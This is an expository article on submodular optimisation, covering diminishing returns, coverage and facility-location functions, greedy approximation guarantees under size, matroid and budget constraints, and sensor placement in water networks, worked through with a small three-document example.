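# Submodular optimisation for allocating limited choices to AI systems and other agents, and where its assumptions fail

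## Diminishing returns, monotonicity and coverage

Submodular optimisation is the mathematics of choosing a good set of items when each further item adds less than it would have added earlier. For example, an engineer may have a hundred places to put sensors but money for only ten. A health agency may be able to train only a few people in a village, hoping that they will tell the others. A program that answers questions with a language model may be able to show the model only five documents out of thousands. In each case, the chooser can pick at most k items from a longer list, called the ground set, and the value depends on the whole selection. Two excellent sensors placed side by side are worth barely more than one because they collect much of the same information.

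If each item had a fixed value, we could find the best k items by sorting the list and taking the top k. When an item's value depends on which others are chosen, the safe method is to score every possible set, but there are far too many. A list of 100 items contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. A computer that scored a million sets a second would need about 200 days to score them all, and for a list of 1,000 items it would need more than eight billion years. Edmonds (1971), in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm*, called such problems "astronomically finite" and wanted algorithms that were "better than finite".

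No method can guarantee a good choice for every value function unless it is prepared to try every set. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives a short argument for this. Suppose a value function gives every set the same score, except for one hidden set with a much higher score. Looking at any other set reveals nothing about where the hidden one is, so a method that stops before trying them all can miss it, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Unlike most claims that a problem is hard, this one does not rest on an unproved conjecture about computation, because no amount of computation can make up for the missing information. A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how the values of different sets relate to one another, and diminishing returns is one such assumption. Finding the very best set is still NP-hard in general, as *Submodular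 Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) notes, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds. But with diminishing returns, simply adding the best next item each time gives a result that is provably close to the best.

### The definitions, on three documents

A set function f assigns a number to every subset of the ground set. Assume throughout that the empty set is worth zero. The marginal gain of an item x, given a set A already chosen, is the rise in value when x joins:

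f(x | A) = f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A)

Suppose a reader needs eight facts, numbered 1 to 8, and can choose from three documents. Document P contains facts 1 to 4, Q contains facts 5 to 8, and R contains facts 2 to 6. Let the value of a set of documents be the number of different facts it contains. The marginal gains are as follows.

| Document | Chosen first | After P | After Q | After R | After both others |
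|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (facts 1–4) | 4 | – | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Q (facts 5–8) | 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 |
| R (facts 2–6) | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 0 |

No entry is negative, so f is monotone. This means f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever A is contained in B, so adding an item never lowers the value of a set.

The other property shows up along the rows. Q brings four facts to an empty folder but only two once R is there, since R has already supplied facts 5 and 6. P drops from four to one. R, the best single document, adds nothing at all after the other two. A function is submodular if this holds everywhere: for any A contained in B, and any x outside B,

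f(x | A) ≥ f(x | B)

An item's gain may stay level as the set grows (Q is worth four both alone and after P), but it never goes up.

Many texts start from a different inequality, which has to hold for every pair of sets S and T:

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

If S = {P, Q} and T = {Q, R}, the left side is 8 + 7 = 15. The right side is 8 + 4 = 12, because all three documents together are worth 8 and the shared document Q is worth 4. The slack in the inequality is 3, which counts the duplicated facts (2, 3 and 4) that P and R both state and Q does not.

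The two forms are equivalent. To derive the statement about gains from the union-intersection form, let A be inside B and x outside B, with S = A ∪ {x} and T = B. Their union is B ∪ {x} and their intersection is A, so f(A ∪ {x}) + f(B) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) + f(A), which rearranges into the statement about gains. For the converse, Dutta and colleagues take the items that are in S but not in T and add them one at a time to both S ∩ T and T, which become S and S ∪ T respectively. At every step the first set lies inside the second, so the gain in the first is at least as large. Summing the gains gives f(S) − f(S ∩ T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) − f(T), which rearranges into the union-intersection form.

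This form also shows why diminishing returns rules out the hidden set. If we split the hidden set into two smaller parts with no elements in common, both parts and their empty intersection have the ordinary score, but their union has the high one. The right side is therefore larger than the left.

If the inequality is reversed for every pair of sets, f is supermodular, and items become more valuable alongside others, as milk does with coffee in one of Bilmes's examples. If it holds with equality throughout, f is modular, and the value of a set is the sum of fixed weights. Many functions are none of the three. Submodularity and monotonicity don't imply each other. The square of the number of chosen items is monotone but has increasing returns, while a function that subtracts a fixed amount for each item is modular (hence submodular) but decreases with every addition.

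Checking the definition by brute force is as impractical as solving the problem by brute force. Schrijver proves in *Submodular functions and polymatroids* that it is enough to check two items at a time: for every set U and any two items s and t outside it, f(U ∪ {s}) + f(U ∪ {t}) must be at least f(U) + f(U ∪ {s, t}). That still means six inequalities for three documents and more than a hundred billion for thirty, so in practice people establish submodularity by proof. Two kinds of function cover a large share of the cases.

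### Coverage and facility location

The document example is a coverage function, which counts the targets that at least one chosen item reaches, or adds up their weights if some targets matter more than others. It is monotone because adding a document cannot remove a fact from the folder. To see that it is submodular, let A be a subset of B. The gain from adding a document x to B is the number of facts in x that no document in B states. Those facts are also missing from A, because every document in A is also in B. Adding x to A therefore gains all of those facts and possibly more. The same argument holds if each fact has a non-negative weight.

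The value here adds up over facts, so eight facts are worth eight in any order. But a set of documents can be worth less than the sum of their separate values, because the documents share some facts. *Submodular Optimization*, the documentation for the apricot software library, uses nearly the same example, with sentences in place of documents and distinct words in place of facts.

Coverage is all or nothing: a document states a fact or it doesn't. Often the match is a matter of degree, and then the facility-location function is the natural choice. The name comes from the problem of siting warehouses, where each client gets its deliveries from the open warehouse that serves it best. Let w(i, j) ≥ 0 be the benefit to target j of item i, or the similarity between them. Then

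F(A) = the sum, over all targets j, of the largest w(i, j) among the items i in A

with zero for the empty set. Each target counts only its best representative. Write m(j, A) for the score of that representative. When x joins A, target j gains w(x, j) − m(j, A) if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. The gain is never negative, so F is monotone. If A is contained in B, then m(j, B) is at least m(j, A), because the best of a longer list is at least as good as the best of a shorter one. The newcomer has a higher bar to clear, and its gain for target j is smaller or equal. That is true of each target separately and therefore of the sum.

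Suppose that R only sketches its five facts, scoring 0.5 on each, while P and Q treat theirs fully and score 1 on each. P adds 4 on its own but only 2.5 after R, because it gains a full point for fact 1 and half a point each for improving on facts 2, 3 and 4. R still adds nothing after P and Q.

Coverage is the special case of facility location in which every score is 0 or 1. Conversely, Bilmes shows that any facility-location function is a weighted sum of coverage functions, one for each level of quality. In the example just given, one coverage function counts the facts that some chosen document at least sketches, the other counts the facts that some chosen document treats fully, and each has a weight of one half.

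Coverage can also be probabilistic. If document v conveys fact u with probability p(u, v), independently of the other documents, the probability that at least one document conveys u is one minus the product of their failure probabilities. If two documents each have a 0.5 chance of conveying the fact, adding the second raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of only 0.25. This function is also monotone and submodular, and it suits cases where a single exposure may not be enough.

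### Rules for checking a new objective

Designers of selection systems usually want to combine several goals, with weights and caps, rather than only count coverage. A few rules let them build such an objective from parts they already know to be submodular.

A weighted sum of submodular functions is submodular if the weights are non-negative, because the inequalities that define submodularity still hold when multiplied by those weights and added. The weights must not be negative because a negative weight turns a submodular function into a supermodular one.

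Applying a concave, non-decreasing function φ to a monotone submodular function f also preserves submodularity. A concave function is one whose slope never increases, such as a square root or a cap. Let A be a subset of B. Because f is monotone, f(B) is at least as large as f(A), and because f is submodular, adding x to B raises f by no more than adding it to A. Since φ is non-decreasing and its slope never increases, adding x to B also raises φ(f) by no more than adding it to A. So if the reader of the eight facts can use only six, the objective min(6, f) is still submodular, and the cap reduces Q's gain after R from two to one.

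That rule can fail without monotonicity, as Schrijver shows with two items, a and b. The empty set is worth 1, a alone 0, b alone 2, and the pair 1. Capping every value at 1 lowers b to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The two single items then sum to 1, while the pair and the empty set sum to 2, so the submodular inequality fails. The uncapped function is modular, with a weight of −1 on a and +1 on b, so the example also refutes a looser rule in some teaching material. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 5*, lists a concave function of any modular function as submodular, whereas Bilmes requires the weights to be non-negative, which the example shows is necessary.

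The last rule is that a submodular function stays submodular once part of the choice is settled. If a set B has already been chosen, every other set S can be measured by what it adds to B, which is f(S ∪ B) − f(B). This new measure is submodular because the gain of x given S under it equals the gain of x given S ∪ B under f. With R already in the folder, P adds 1, Q adds 2 and the pair adds 3. A person who has already made or inherited some choices therefore faces a smaller problem of the same kind, which makes it possible to analyse a method that picks one item at a time.

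An editor choosing documents for a briefing might first draft an objective that adds three terms. The first is the number of facts covered, weighted by importance. The second takes the square root of the number of chosen documents on each topic and sums over topics. The third is a facility-location term for how well the selection represents the archive. All three are monotone and submodular, so their sum is too. The second term qualifies because the number of documents on a topic is modular, with weights of 0 and 1, and the square root is concave and increasing.

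The editor then subtracts 1.5 points per document to keep the briefing short. This penalty is modular, so returns still diminish, but the score may no longer be monotone. If the score otherwise counts only facts, adding P after R now changes it by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Penalising pairs of similar documents also preserves diminishing returns, because the sum of pairwise similarities is supermodular and its negative is submodular, but it too may break monotonicity. With a bonus for including both a claim and its rebuttal, the rules no longer guarantee that the total is submodular. Neither document earns the bonus alone, so each one's gain can rise when the other is present.

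Scoring for fairness can also break diminishing returns. Suppose the briefing has two readers and the editor scores each selection by whichever reader learns less. If the first reader can follow only P and the second only Q, then P and Q each score 0 alone but 4 together, even though each reader's own score is submodular. Scarlett states that the minimum of two submodular functions need not be submodular, though it is when the difference between them is monotone.

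### Overlap, and what has to be true

All of these examples have diminishing returns because items share some of their content, a set gets credit for shared content only once, and a larger set has already collected more of it. Bilmes explains that items lose value only to the extent that they resemble those already chosen, so maximising a submodular function favours variety. The overlap can also be statistical dependence. Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of the uncertainty in a group of random quantities, obeys the same inequality because knowing more of the quantities can never increase the average uncertainty about the next one.

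Bilmes illustrates the effect with 1,000 points scattered on a plane. Ten points chosen for a high facility-location value spread out over the whole cloud. Three random draws of ten leave large regions empty or pick close neighbours. The example is hardly a test, and Bilmes adds that the function has to be set up appropriately. If the similarity score ignored what matters, the ten items would differ in ways that don't matter.

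The theory applies to a real decision only if the items substitute for one another, surplus items do no harm, and someone can compute a set's value. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Items are complements rather than substitutes when one adds more value if the other is included, as with a claim and its rebuttal. One test of a proposed application is whether any item is worthless alone but valuable alongside others. Such an item's gain rises as the set grows, which the definition of submodularity forbids.

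The assumption that adding items does no harm is easy to justify when the recipient can ignore useless ones. The value of a set is then the value of its best subset. Adding items leaves every existing subset available, so the best subset is at least as good as before and the value function is monotone. This holds for a researcher who has an afternoon to read a folder of documents. But if the researcher has only ten minutes, a longer folder can leave them knowing less, because it takes time to discover that a document is useless.

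Textbooks spend the least time on the requirement about computing values. Writing out a set function takes a number for every subset, so Buchbinder and Feldman (2017), in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems*, assume a "value oracle", a procedure that returns f(A) for any set A, and they judge an algorithm's efficiency largely by how many times it calls the procedure. For the documents, f(A) is easy to compute from a table of which document states which fact. Making the table is most of the work, and mistakes in it affect the choice. If the table wrongly credits R with fact 1, P's gain after R falls to zero and P appears not worth including. Where the value of a set comes from a simulation or an experiment, each call takes time or money and may return only an estimate. The function being computed, such as the number of facts stated, is also often a proxy for something that can't be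 computed, such as what the reader understands.

### Origins

The inequality is older than its use in optimisation. Schrijver traces it to work in lattice theory by Bergmann in 1929 and Birkhoff in 1933. Hassler Whitney noticed that rank obeys it in his 1935 paper on matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. The rank of a collection of matrix columns is the number of independent directions they span. A new column adds one direction or none, and if it adds none to a small collection, it adds none to any larger collection that contains it.

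According to Cunningham (2012), in *The Coming of the Matroids*, none of these early papers appears to suggest a connection with optimisation. Jack Edmonds made that connection in the 1960s. His 1970 paper, *Submodular Functions, Matroids, and Certain Polyhedra*, is the usual starting point of the modern subject, but it deals with a different problem from the one described here. Edmonds used a submodular function as the constraint, capping the total amount assigned to any group of items, and showed that a greedy rule exactly maximises a weighted sum of the individual amounts. When the submodular function is instead the objective, greedy selection is in general only approximate.

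In 1983, László Lovász linked submodular functions to ordinary calculus-style optimisation by extending set functions from whole items to fractional amounts. He proved, as Cunningham recounts, that the extension is convex exactly when the function is submodular. Convex functions are bowl-shaped, which makes their lowest point easy to find, and efficient methods can minimise a submodular function exactly. Submodular functions also share some properties with concave functions, the shape that diminishing returns suggests. The convexity does not directly help find the maximum. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions II* how to maximise a submodular function when choosing at most K items, and observed that several hard combinatorial problems have this form.

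## What greedy selection guarantees

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the allowed item with the largest marginal gain. To choose ten items from a list of 100, it computes only 955 marginal gains. (Lazy evaluation, which skips gains that cannot be the largest, usually needs far fewer.) In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on how much value this shortcut can lose. If f is monotone and submodular, then the k items that greedy picks are worth at least

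(1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × the value of the best k items

The fraction is 75% for k = 2 and 65% for k = 10. As k grows, it falls towards but never below 1 − 1/e, about 63%, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms.

### The proof, line by line

Let O be a best set of k items. Let S be the set greedy selection has built at any point before it finishes, and let x be the item it picks next. The proof has four lines and follows Scarlett.

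1. f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ S). Adding greedy's picks to the best set cannot lower its value. This is monotonicity.
2. f(O ∪ S) = f(S) + the gains from adding the items of O to S one after another. This is only bookkeeping.
3. Those gains total at most the sum of f(o | S) over the items o in O. Each item now joins S by itself, without the other items of O, and its gain is at least as large. This is submodularity.
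4. That sum is at most k × f(x | S), because greedy picks the item with the largest gain. (Items of O that are already in S add nothing, and monotonicity ensures that x does not add less than nothing.)

Together the lines give f(O) − f(S) ≤ k × f(x | S). The left side is the gap in value between the optimal set and greedy's current set, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The gap starts at f(O), because the empty set is worth zero. After k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × f(O), which is never more than f(O)/e.

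With the three documents and k = 2, greedy selection picks R first for its five facts, then Q, because Q adds two new facts and P would add only one. It ends with seven facts, while P and Q together contain all eight. The theorem guarantees at least six. The gap between greedy's total and the optimal eight starts at 8, and each pick must at least halve it. R reduces the gap to 3, and Q reduces it to 1.

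A small change to R brings greedy down to its guarantee. Let R contain facts 3 to 6 and a footnote of negligible weight that appears nowhere else. Greedy still picks R first, because the footnote makes it worth slightly more than P or Q. But R shares two facts with each of P and Q, the two best documents, so either one now adds only two new facts, and greedy finishes with six of the eight.

The argument still works if greedy selection continues past k picks. In Scarlett's general version, ℓ greedy picks achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the value of the best k items. So 2k picks guarantee at least 86% of that value, and 5k picks guarantee at least 99.3%.

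The first three lines also hold for any set S, however it was chosen, so we can use them to check a finished selection. The best k items are worth at most f(S) plus the k largest remaining gains. Once R (in its original form) and Q are selected, the only remaining gain is the one fact P would add, so no pair of documents can contain more than eight facts. The seven facts greedy selection found are therefore at least 7/8 of the optimum, and we can establish this without finding the best pair.

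### Why no efficient method promises more

Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved in 1978 that no method can improve on greedy's guarantee of 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount without exponentially many evaluations of f. *Nearly-Linear Query Algorithm for Submodular Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) recounts this result.

Jan Vondrák's *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems* (2011) gives a general explanation of such limits. Suppose the items fall into s hidden groups of equal size, and the chooser may take as many items as one group contains. Taking a share p of a group gives a chance p of success, independently for each group, and the value of a selection is the chance of at least one success. A whole group is worth 1. A selection spread evenly takes 1/s of every group and is worth 1 − (1 − 1/s)^s, which is 0.75 for two groups and approaches 1 − 1/e as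 s grows.

The groups are unlabelled, and a set chosen without knowing them will almost certainly be spread almost evenly across them. Vondrák's construction adjusts the function slightly so that all such sets of the same size have exactly the same value. Evaluating the function on these sets then reveals nothing about the groups, so an efficient method can do no better than the evenly spread value. This is a milder form of the hidden set that defeats every search when nothing is known about f.

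The example also shows that the limit depends on what fraction of the list the chooser may take. With two groups, k is half of the list and the limit is 75%. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (2024) works out the limit for other fractions and finds that coverage functions allow slightly better guarantees than monotone submodular functions in general.

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard for coverage functions, even when the algorithm can read the full table of which items reach which targets.

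All these results concern worst-case instances rather than typical ones, and Scarlett notes that greedy often does much better than 63% in practice. Whether 63% is good enough depends on the problem. Reaching 630,000 people when a million was possible may be fine, but a sensor network that watches 63% of a building when full coverage was possible is a disappointment. The percentage is also relative to the best set that can be chosen from the list, so even the optimum is poor if the list contains nothing good.

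### One item from each group

Many choices have a separate limit for each group of options. A manager may have to give each of five agents one task, or an editor may want one document from each of several archives. This kind of limit is called a partition matroid, and it lets the chooser take up to a fixed number of options from each group. More generally, a matroid is a rule about which sets are allowed that has two properties. Removing items from an allowed set leaves an allowed set, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one and the result is still allowed.

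Under a matroid constraint, greedy selection's guarantee drops to half of the optimal value. Suppose a reader may take one document from each of two shelves. The first shelf holds A, with facts 1 to 4 and a footnote of negligible value, and B, with facts 5 to 8. The second shelf holds only C, with facts 1 to 4. Greedy selection takes A first because of the footnote, and C then adds nothing, so the reader gets four facts when B and C would have supplied all eight.

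When a selection takes one item per group, greedy always achieves at least half the best possible value. Let S be greedy's finished set and O the best selection. When greedy filled a group, O's item from that group was still available, so greedy's pick gained at least as much as that item would have gained then. By submodularity, this is at least as much as O's item would add to S. Summing over the groups, f(S) is at least the total that the items of O would each add to S. By submodularity again, this total is at least f(O ∪ S) − f(S), which by monotonicity is at least f(O) − f(S). So f(S) is at least half of f(O). In 1978, Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved the same bound for every matroid. If a selection has to satisfy m matroids at once, greedy still guarantees 1/(m + 1) of the best value.

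For about 30 years nobody knew whether an efficient method could do better than one half. Gruia Călinescu, Chandra Chekuri, Martin Pál and Jan Vondrák then reached 1 − 1/e with the continuous greedy algorithm, which avoids committing to an item outright. It gives every item a probability, initially zero, and works with the average value of the random set that includes each item independently with its probability. This average is the multilinear extension of f. At each step the algorithm does the following:

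- It draws random sets to estimate how much each item would add on average.
- It finds the allowed set whose items have the largest total of these average gains.
- It raises the probability of each of those items by a small amount, say 0.01.

After a hundred steps, the probabilities describe a mixture of allowed sets. A rounding procedure then turns the mixture into a single allowed set. Buchbinder and Feldman (2023) explain in *Constrained Submodular Maximization via New Bounds for DR-Submodular Functions* that rounding loses nothing for matroids.

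On the two shelves, the first step raises the probabilities of A and C to 0.01. C now has a small chance of already supplying facts 1 to 4, so A's average gain falls just below 4 while B's stays at 4. Every later step therefore raises B and C. At the end B has probability 0.99 and C has probability 1, so the result is almost always the best pair. The general proof resembles the one for plain greedy. The total gain available at each step is at least the remaining distance to the optimum, so the distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, and at most 1/e of the initial distance is left at the end.

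### Budgets

Items often differ in cost, and the limit is then on the total cost. Greedy selection can do very badly in this case if it takes the item with the largest gain each time, regardless of cost. With a budget of 10, it would choose one item that costs 10 and adds 11 over ten items that each cost 1 and add 10, for a total gain of 11 instead of 100.

Changing the rule to take the largest gain per unit of cost can also leave greedy far from the best value. Suppose the budget is 10, one item is worth 2 at cost 1, and another is worth 10 at cost 10. Greedy buys the first item because it offers 2 per unit of cost and the second offers 1. The second item then no longer fits the budget, so the final value is 2 when 10 was possible. If the second item's value, its cost and the budget were all 1,000, greedy would still end with 2.

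Taking the better of greedy's result and the best single item that fits the budget guarantees at least about 32% of the optimum. In the example, this returns the item worth 10. Suppose gain-per-cost greedy runs until an item from the best selection no longer fits, and we add that item anyway. The set is now over budget, but the usual argument, counting money spent instead of picks, shows that it is worth at least 63% of the optimum. Its value is at most greedy's value plus that of the best single item, so the better of those two is worth at least half of that 63%.

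The true figure is higher. Earlier work had placed it between 0.427 and 0.42945, and Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) determined it exactly in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*≈0.42944*. In their worst case, the best selection contains two large items, each using about 46% of the budget. Greedy instead picks many small items, each of which duplicates a little of the large items' value but offers slightly more value per unit of budget. By the time it has used 54% of the budget, neither large item fits, and the small items have already reduced the value that either would add.

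The guarantee depends on small details of the program. Baliga and colleagues show that it falls to 0.358 if the program stops at the first item that does not fit instead of skipping it and continuing. A variant called Greedy+Max tries adding the best single item to every intermediate set that greedy passes through, and *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) proves that this reaches one half. Starting the greedy run from every possible set of up to three items restores the full 1 − 1/e, but according to Dutta and colleagues the number of evaluations grows with the fifth power of the length of the list. These changes are often unnecessary, because gain-per-cost greedy by itself guarantees 59% if no item costs more than a tenth of the budget.

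This kind of budget assumes that the cost of a set is the sum of its items' costs. In *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint*, Srivastava and Teng (2026) study costs where each item adds more as the set grows, as when every new team member has to exchange messages with all the others. They show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum for all such costs. Their guarantee therefore depends on a number γ, which is 0 when costs are additive and approaches 1 as the extra cost of combining items becomes more severe. Greedy selection by gain per added cost then guarantees 1 − e^(−(1−γ)) of the optimum, but its last pick may exceed the budget. When the cost is the square of the number of items, γ is 2/3, so the guarantee is only 28% of the optimum, for a set that may cost up to four times the budget.

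Their experimental results look much better than that. They simulated language-model agents that debate questions over several rounds, and used the algorithm to choose which agents should take part. With 15 agents, its results nearly matched those of an exhaustive search, and with 100 it beat simpler greedy rules. But the simulated agents could only switch from a wrong answer to a right one, whereas real debaters can also talk each other out of a correct answer, so adding an agent never did harm in the simulation as it could in a real debate.

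### When items can do harm

Without monotonicity, greedy selection loses its guarantee. Suppose one item is worth 2 and twenty others are worth 1 each, but any set that contains the first item is worth exactly 2. With k = 10, greedy takes that item first. No other item adds value after that, so the final value is 2, whereas ten of the other items would have been worth 10. With k = 1,000 and at least 1,000 of the other items, greedy would still get 2, when the best possible value is 1,000.

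This function has diminishing returns, because the harmful item adds 2 minus the number of other items already present, which falls as the set grows. But the proof fails at its first line, because adding the greedy pick to the best ten items lowers their value from 10 to 2.

Random greedy, which Niv Buchbinder and colleagues published in 2014, makes such a mistake less likely. At each of k steps, it lists the k items with the largest marginal gains and picks one at random. If fewer than k items have a positive gain, it fills the remaining places with blanks that add nothing. In the example, the harmful item has a one in ten chance of being picked at the first step and at most a one in ten chance at the second. After two other items have been picked, its gain is zero and it drops off the list. Random greedy therefore gets the full 10 at least 81% of the time, and its average value is at least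 8.48.

For non-negative submodular functions, random greedy guarantees at least 1/e of the optimum on average, about 37%. Each step adds any given item with probability at most 1/k, so the item is still unselected after i steps with probability at least (1 − 1/k)^i. By submodularity, adding the random set to O preserves at least that fraction of f(O) on average. This bound replaces the monotonicity step in the proof, and the rest of the argument uses this slowly shrinking target instead of f(O). After k steps, the average value is at least (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) of the optimum, which is never below 1/e. *Breaking Barriers* (Chen, Chen and Kuhnle, 2025) notes that random greedy still reaches 1 − 1/e on average if f turns out to be monotone, so using it as a precaution does not weaken the average guarantee.

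For several years researchers conjectured that 1/e was the best possible ratio without monotonicity. Later work raised the ratio to 0.371, then to 0.372 and 0.385, as Chen, Nath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Discretely Beyond 1/e*. Buchbinder and Feldman reached 0.401. In October 2026, Aggarwal and Lu (2026) raised it to 4/9 (0.444) in *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, and Aggarwal and Du (2026) raised it to 0.464 in *A (2√3-3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*. Both 2026 results hold under any matroid constraint, which includes a size limit.

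The proved ceiling fell in the same month. *On Maximizing Sums of Non-monotone Submodular and Linear Functions* (2022) had set it at 0.478 for a size limit. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Kuhnle, 2026) lowered it to 8/17, or about 0.4706, and Aggarwal and Lu proved a ceiling of 0.4704. The best possible guarantee under a size limit therefore lies between 0.464 and 0.4704.

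These advances matter more for theory than for practice. The methods that reach 0.401 and above work with probabilities, as continuous greedy does, and must estimate averages by sampling. Chen and colleagues cite a run of one continuous algorithm that needed more than a billion evaluations to choose ten items from 87. Their own method works directly on sets. It improves a selection by swapping items, uses the result to guide random greedy, and guarantees almost 0.385. It found better sets than plain or random greedy on lists of up to 10,000 items, with about twice as many evaluations as random greedy.

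With no limit on size, the problem is easier. Flipping a coin for each item gives a quarter of the optimum on average. A better method keeps two sets, one that starts empty and one that starts with every item. It considers each item once, comparing the gain from adding it to the first set with the gain from removing it from the second. It then makes one of these two changes at random, with probability proportional to its gain (counting negative gains as zero). The two sets are identical by the end, and Dutta and colleagues report that this method reaches half the optimum, which is the best possible.

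### Curvature and the submodularity ratio

The 63% guarantee holds even when items overlap as much as possible. Curvature measures how much they actually overlap. It compares each item's gain when all the other items are present with its value alone, as a fraction. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these fractions, so it is 0 if the items' values add up and 1 if some item adds nothing once all the others are present.

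For a monotone submodular function with curvature c, greedy under a size limit guarantees

(1 − e^(−c)) / c

At c = 0.5, every item adds at least half of its standalone value whatever else the set contains, and greedy selection guarantees 79% of the optimal value. The guarantee is 63% at c = 1 and approaches 100% as c falls to 0. Under a single matroid constraint, it is 1/(1 + c), or 67% at c = 0.5.

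The improvement comes from the first line of the proof. Monotonicity only ensures that adding greedy's picks to the best set doesn't lower its value. When curvature is below 1, the picks also add some value. If S and O share no items, f(O ∪ S) is at least f(O) + (1 − c) × f(S). Greedy's guarantee is still slightly below the best possible. Dutta and colleagues report that the best possible guarantee in terms of curvature is 1 − c/e, which is 82% at c = 0.5.

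Curvature takes little computation, since it needs only two gains per item. But a single redundant item makes c = 1, and the formula then gives no improvement. This happens with the three documents, because R adds nothing after P and Q. In a long list of documents or training examples, at least one item is likely to be redundant given all the rest.

The submodularity ratio g measures how close a function comes to having diminishing returns. For a set S and a group T of further items, consider the total gain from adding each item of T to S separately, divided by the gain from adding all of T together. The ratio g is the smallest value of this fraction over all choices of S and T for which the group adds something, capped at 1. For a submodular function, the separate gains always total at least the joint gain, so g = 1.

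Suppose that a claim and its rebuttal are worth 1 each alone but 4 together. The separate gains total 2, the joint gain is 4, and if these are the only two items then g is 0.5. In the proof, the submodularity line now holds only up to the factor g, so each pick closes at least g/k of the remaining distance rather than 1/k. Greedy under a size limit then guarantees

1 − e^(−g)

which is 39% at g = 0.5 and returns to 63% at g = 1. If the claim and the rebuttal are each worthless without the other, g is 0 and nothing remains of the guarantee. One such pair anywhere in the list has this effect, even if it has little to do with the best selection. And g is much harder to find than c, because the definition runs over exponentially many pairs of sets. Anyone who wants to rely on it usually has to derive a lower bound from the structure of the problem.

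### When each pick is slightly wrong

So far greedy has known the marginal gains exactly. If they come from a simulation or a survey, the item that looks best may not be the best. Suppose that each pick x has a true gain at most ε below the largest one available. Every item o in the best set then satisfies f(o | S) ≤ f(x | S) + ε. Adding this up over the k items of O gives

f(O) ≤ f(S) + k × f(x | S) + kε

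Moving kε to the left side produces the original inequality with f(O) − kε in place of f(O). The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, and the final set is worth at least

(1 − 1/e) × (f(O) − kε)

The errors add up over the k picks but do not compound. If the best ten items are worth 100 and each pick is off by at most 1, the guarantee falls from 63 to 57. If each pick is off by up to 5, it falls to 32. It reaches zero when ε, the maximum error per pick, is 10, the average value per item in the best set.

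A pick's gain can fall short of the best available gain by twice the error in the estimates. If every estimated gain is within 1 of the truth, the estimate may be 1 too high for the chosen item and 1 too low for the best item, so ε is 2. If the shortfall is instead proportional, and each pick achieves at least half of the largest available gain, greedy selection guarantees 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of the optimal value. This is the same guarantee as for a submodularity ratio of 0.5.

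Suppose the chooser wants to maximise f but picks each item using a proxy. The bound still applies if f is monotone and submodular and each pick adds at most ε less to f than the best available item would. Checking the second condition requires measuring f, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

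## Placing sensors

Water utilities can install sensors in their pipes to detect contamination, but a city's network has thousands of junctions and sensors are expensive. Choosing which junctions to monitor suits submodular optimisation unusually well because sensors may detect some of the same contamination but don't interfere with one another, adding one doesn't make detection worse, and utilities can simulate what any set of sensors would achieve.

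In 2006 a research competition, the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, posed this problem for two realistic networks. *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (Leskovec, Krause and colleagues, 2007) treats it as one case of a wider problem. Krause, Leskovec and colleagues describe their competition entry in more detail in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* (2008). The larger network had more than 12,000 nodes, mostly pipe junctions. Any node could hold a sensor, so the nodes are the ground set. Each scenario is a contamination that starts at one node at one of 288 possible times, so there are about 3.6 million scenarios.

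For each scenario i, a simulator of water flow calculates the time T(s, i) at which the contaminant reaches node s, which is infinite if it never does. A set of sensors A detects the contamination when the first of them does, at time T(A, i). The harm done by then is a penalty π(i, t), such as the number of people affected by time t, and it never falls as t increases. If scenario i has probability P(i), the value of the set is the expected reduction in harm:

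R(A) = the sum, over all scenarios i, of P(i) × [π(i, ∞) − π(i, T(A, i))]

The competition scored entries on detection time, people affected, contaminated water consumed and likelihood of detection. Each criterion corresponds to a choice of penalty. For likelihood of detection, the penalty is 1 if no sensor ever detects the contamination and 0 otherwise, so R is a coverage function.

In general R is a facility-location function with scenarios as the targets, because only the first sensor to detect the contamination matters in each scenario. Suppose a contamination affects 100 more people every hour for ten hours. A sensor that detects it after four hours spares 600 people if it is the only one. It spares only 200 more if another sensor would have detected the contamination after six hours, and none if another would have detected it after three. Adding other sensors never increases the new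 sensor's gain, and that gain is never negative.

This argument assumes that people stop drinking the water as soon as a sensor detects the contaminant. Krause and colleagues note that a fixed delay in the response is easy to include. The model also leaves out false alarms. If each extra sensor produced more false alarms, and the water utility began to ignore alarms, adding a sensor could do harm.

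Krause and colleagues ran all 3.6 million simulations in advance and stored the results, so they could evaluate a set of sensors just by looking up detection times. The problem they solved was 72 times larger than any in the earlier literature. A rival integer programming method had to reduce the 288 starting times per node to four.

### Reusing old gains

Even with stored results, plain greedy selection wastes effort because it recomputes every location's gain after every pick. Leskovec and colleagues avoided most of this recomputation with CELF (cost-effective lazy forward selection). Under submodularity, a location's gain can only fall as more locations are picked, so CELF can use a gain computed earlier as an upper bound on the current one.

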